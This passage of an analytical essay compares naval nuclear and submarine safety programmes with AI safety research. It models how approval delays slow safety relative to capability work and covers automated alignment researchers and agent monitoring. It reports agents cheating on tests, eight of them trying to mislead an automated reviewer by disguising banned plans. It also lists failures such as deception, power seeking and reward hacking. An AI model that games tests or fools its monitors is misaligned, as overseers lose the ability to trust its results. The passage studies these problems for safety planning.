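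According to testimony summarised by the Department of Energy, the programme's headquarters approves every detail of a reactor's design and every procedure, and very rarely approves waivers. Its staff inspect the work on site every day, and operators report anything unusual as it happens.

The programme's director also has unusual independence. An executive order, which Congress made law in 1984, lets the director set and enforce the programme's own safety standards. The director also controls purchasing and security, and is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. Bowman, who ran the programme in 2003, credits this single technical authority over design, construction and operation (*2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). A safety engineer doesn't have to compete with a separate reactor department for exceptions, because the director answers for both the reactor's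 performance and its safety.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2002), an independent federal agency, called Naval Reactors a model programme and wrote that the programme's staff received much less radiation than staff in the Energy Department as a whole. The board also quoted a report to Congress that praised the programme's "focused mission, strong leadership, clear lines of authority". The board did not run the programme, so it lacked Bowman's obvious interest in defending it.

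### SUBSAFE

Rickover's authority covered the reactor, not the hull or the ballast tanks. On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank, killing all 129 people aboard. Most likely, a pipe joint burst, seawater sprayed the electrical panels and the submarine lost propulsion. It then couldn't empty its ballast tanks fast enough to surface. Investigators found faults in the submarine's design, in the brazing of its pipe joints and in the ultrasonic inspections that were supposed to catch weak joints.

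The Navy began the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, that year. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) describes its purpose as providing "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull keeps water out and that the crew can recover from flooding. Engineers certify the materials, work and testing for everything that affects those two aims. Other parts of the Navy handle other dangers.

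The Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE, says the Navy had no real doctrinal guide to submarine safety before the loss of USS Thresher. The Navy then spent about ten years researching new methods and issued a requirements manual in 1974. It kept building submarines in the meantime, so some were already at sea before the safety work was finished.

Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified. Total losses were rare even before the programme began in 1963, so luck could explain part of the record, though 50 years is a long time for the certified fleet to go without one.

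Other agencies have found the programme hard to copy quickly. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report 2* (2003) describes a team that NASA formed in August 2002 to learn from SUBSAFE and later from Naval Reactors. The study was still under way when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003.

### Why the Navy kept its safety work

In both Navy programmes, the people in charge of safety could hold up the ship. This changes which waivers are worth having. Suppose a government AI project may not use a model at the dangerous level until researchers have completed N units of safety work. The wait is then

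the larger of K·f_c/c and N·f_s/s

With the earlier numbers and N = 50, capability work takes four years without friction and safety work takes five. If f_s is 2, safety work takes ten years, and the director gains nothing by removing the last obstacles to capability work. Removing the friction in safety work would save five years, so a director in a hurry would have a good reason to get the evaluators their computing power and clearances first.

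This works only if the director can't waive the requirement. Rickover's successors could refuse exceptions because the law gave them that authority. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive requirements set by law, so Congress could protect a safety requirement by writing it into the law that creates the project. But the missed report on the testing office shows that officials can still ignore a legal duty for a while.

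Sandia's engineers understood the older weapons very well, but their independence didn't help because they could only advise the officials who kept those weapons in service. The AEC's regulators had the authority to refuse licences, but they depended on Shaw's division for the research they needed to make those decisions.

Disasters also shape governments' priorities. The loss of the submarine Thresher led to SUBSAFE within months, and failures in Vietnam helped persuade Congress to create the testing office. The effect may not last. SUBSAFE has continued through several generations of officers, but Hegseth cut the testing office to a fraction of its size 42 years after Congress created it. Governments can also act in advance, as Rickover did by setting high standards before any disaster with a naval reactor. An AI project would need to do the same if its first serious accident might be too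 large to recover from.

### How much the cases can prove

As with Oak Ridge and Chernobyl, people write most about the programmes that went badly or unusually well, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often hurried governments sacrifice safety work. Suppose 30 of 100 hurried programmes granted waivers only for capability work. If historians write about half of those but only a tenth of the other 70, they will describe 15 bad cases and 7 others. A reader of those accounts would think the problem affects about two-thirds of hurried programmes, when it affects 30%. A fair estimate would need a list of programmes under pressure, drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out, and a record of every exception each side requested.

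Private companies also cut corners under pressure. General Electric and Westinghouse competed so hard that they sold reactors at a loss, and they made them larger before anyone had shown that the backup cooling worked. There, the government slowed the safety research while the rush came from private firms, which is closer to today's arrangement than to a full takeover. But AI companies have sometimes stopped, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. None of these cases includes a private programme that did the same work as the government's, so they can't show whether a takeover would make the imbalance worse.

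Submarine safety also differs from much AI safety research. A SUBSAFE inspector can measure whether a pipe joint meets the standard, but an alignment researcher doesn't yet know what requirements would make a very capable model safe, so she wouldn't know what to check even if she had the power to stop a launch.

Shaw's career best illustrates this difference. He had been an aide to Rickover and brought Rickover's quality methods to the AEC. Those methods worked well for submarine reactors, which had to run for years with people living beside them. LOFT was a short experiment in a remote desert, meant to find out something nobody knew, and the scientists there couldn't see why it needed parts fit for a submarine. A government project could probably use SUBSAFE's approach to certify that its test environments are sealed and its monitors work. But if it demanded the same certification for every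 exploratory experiment, it could delay alignment research for years, as Shaw delayed LOFT.

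## Approval delays when AI systems do much of the research

Human approval takes about as long whether people or AI systems do the research that follows, so it takes up a larger share of the total time as AI speeds up the research. Suppose a study needs 20 days of approval and 100 days of work. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the study takes 30 days instead of 120, which is only a fourfold gain. If approval took 5 days, the same speedup would shorten the study from 105 days to 15, a sevenfold gain.

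If AI does d days of work k times as fast and approval takes a days, the gain is

(d + a) / (d/k + a)

The gain stays below 1 + d/a however fast the AI is. This limit is 6 when approval takes 20 days and 21 when it takes 5, so the kind of work that needs more human sign-off falls behind. The last column of the table applies this to the safety-margin model, in which the project's researchers complete 40 units of safety work when there is no friction. It assumes that AI speeds up both kinds of work equally, and that approval takes 20 days for safety studies and 5 for capability studies.

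| Speed of the work itself | Gain with 20 days of approval | Gain with 5 days of approval | Safety progress by the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 times as fast | 1.7 | 1.9 | 31 |
| 10 times as fast | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| 100 times as fast | 5.7 | 17.5 | 11 |

If AI does the work ten times as fast, the dangerous level also arrives after about seven months instead of 4.2 years. Outsiders who do 2 units of safety work a year would add only 1.2 units in that time instead of 8.4, unless AI speeds them up too. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human institutions may not speed up along with AI research.

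They also point out that automated researchers produce more experiments and code for people to review, so assuming a fixed wait may be too optimistic. The approvals office in an earlier example could handle 20 requests a month. If AI raised requests from 20 to 200 a month, the backlog would grow by 180 a month. After six months, a new request would wait more than four years.

Anthropic has already had a mild version of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review had become the bottleneck at the company as Claude wrote more of the code. Code review is a quality check, so the delay it causes isn't bureaucratic friction, but a government project would need the same reviews and add its own approvals.

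### How much research AI systems do now

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale, developed by the research institute Epoch AI, that runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

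Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but didn't work fully alone in any area Anthropic measured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

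OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, though running time is a poor measure of how much they achieved. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

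*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, describes a newer assessment by METR, the outside evaluator that also reviewed OpenAI's safeguards. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for much of the gain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

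Outsiders can't fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

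METR's figure is well above an earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which put engineering at 1.6 times as fast as before but overall AI progress at only about 1.15 times as fast. Those two numbers would be consistent if engineering had taken about a third of the total time and nothing else got faster.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

These figures cover AI research in general, most of which is capability work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can speed up alignment research too. The agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, openly published models.

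| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support |
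| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. An automated monitor then had to approve the code before the agent could train the model. Training took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents posted their results to a shared forum and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours.

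A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Raising a model's test result from 40 to 70 percent, for example, closed half the gap. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the scores from at least three tests using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

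For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures, 30 methods in all. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals, but Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

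Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison between the agents and human researchers, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the best method look better than it is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed a check that the model hadn't become less capable. The researchers might have fixed some of their ideas if they had seen the results.

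The capability check was also fairly weak. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions in the tests, and the check could miss a drop of about 11 points. But the study shows that AI can speed up at least some alignment research. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

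### Whether safety research would fall behind

The agents could work quickly because all ten failures already had tests. They would have no target if a failure were too new or rare to have a test. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

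A related reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that safety is harder to measure, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. A capability team can usually accept an agent's new training method if the model's scores rise, but if an agent reports that a model no longer deceives people, someone has to check whether the model has merely learned to pass the test. METR similarly warned that the doubling it found may apply only to well-specified tasks. If so, exploratory alignment research, which managers already find hard to measure, would gain the least from automation.

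But training runs and data centres may slow capability work even if approvals don't. Suppose a capability project takes 5 days of approval and 100 days of work, including a 60-day training run that AI can't shorten. If AI does the other 40 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 69 days instead of 105, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. A safety study with 20 days of approval and no long training run would still finish four times as fast. In the safety-margin model, researchers would complete about 92 units of safety work before capabilities reach the dangerous level, compared with 35 before AI sped up the work. Friction would still matter a great deal, because cutting the approval time for safety studies from 20 days to 5 would double the 92 units.

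How realistic this is depends on how many chips the safety work needs. Mint reported that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. This is mild evidence that Anthropic's safety teams use agents at least as heavily as its capability teams. The figures don't measure how much useful safety research the agents produced, and a single week may be unusual.

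Capability researchers can also get around some restrictions by switching models, since they can often try an idea on another one. In August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but more work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. A safety researcher who wants to know whether Astra deceives people can't switch, because the tests have to be run on Astra.

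Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams. They recommend that companies compare the two through staff surveys and tests of how well AI does each kind of work. Until companies publish such figures, it seems most likely that research on known, testable failures will keep up with capability work while the search for unknown failures falls behind.

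### Limits to parallel research

Running more agents can only partly make up for slow approvals. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the ability to use a lot of it at once. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

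Trammell identifies two such limits in AI research. Experiments contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, as in the serial research that Yudkowsky and Grace discussed. Researchers also have to share out the work and learn from each other's results, or they will mostly repeat the same things. He describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research:

- If the ability to coordinate researchers grows at least as fast as research effort, progress can accelerate as explosively as the usual models predict.
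- If it grows more slowly than that but still faster than technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, technology may advance at a higher rate without accelerating indefinitely.

He says researchers have barely studied which case is most realistic. These limits may also affect the two kinds of work differently. If capability work depends on a few long training runs and safety work depends on many short tests, extra agents would help safety work more.

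Waiting for human approval can remove the speed advantage of AI agents. In Anthropic's alignment study, five agents sharing 150 attempts would make 30 each in two days. If a person took a day to approve each attempt, an agent that used each result to plan its next attempt would need about 32 days, or 16 times as long. A project could request all the approvals at once by having 150 agents make one attempt each, but then no agent could learn from the others' results.

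Chen and colleagues found some evidence that such learning matters. When they removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23 percent. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, although the agents still had the survey of earlier research. Each result comes from a single run, so neither is strong evidence. Together, the results suggest that agents could still work well on a closed government network, but that strictly limiting what they share with each other might do more harm.

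### Rules for AI agents on secure networks

Security clearance rules are written for people, and some of the checks, such as those on foreign relatives, don't apply to AI agents. One model may also run as thousands of agents at once. A government project would therefore have to decide whether to approve a model, a copy of it, or a particular task.

Approving each new model separately could be very slow. If the project produced a new research model every four months and each one needed a 210-day authorization, each model's replacement would be ready almost three months before the model itself could start work. Even if the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waived the authorization, the project would need another way to control the agents. It could authorize a sealed research environment once and let any model that passes predetermined tests work there.

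The need-to-know rule is harder to apply because an agent studying why a model cheats may need training data, incident reports and weights from separate compartments. Anthropic's alignment agents started a new session for every attempt but kept a file of what they had tried. On a classified network, such a file could carry secrets from one compartment to another. The project could limit each session to the compartments its task requires and check the file before the next session opens it.

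People can't approve every action AI agents take. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked each action beforehand, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. Reviewing a billion decisions in a month, at one minute each, would take around 100,000 full-time staff.

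Automated approval has its own risks. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent retested the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of those eight attempts reached the top three for its failure. A more determined or more capable agent might do better, especially if the reviewer runs on the same model and shares its weaknesses.

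A reasonable compromise would be to let monitors approve small, reversible experiments and have people approve the dangerous ones. If 5 studies in 100 waited 20 days for a person and the rest started at once, the average wait would be one day. But safety research includes tests of hacking ability and weapons knowledge, which a cautious official would want to review. Suppose people had to approve 30 percent of safety studies and only 2 percent of capability studies, with the same 20-day wait, and each study took 10 days of work. Safety work would then take 1.6 times as long and capability work 1.04 times as long, so researchers would complete 26 units of safety work before AI reached the dangerous level, instead of 40. The project could reduce this gap by giving safety requests their own reviewers, who know enough about dangerous tests to decide within a day or two.
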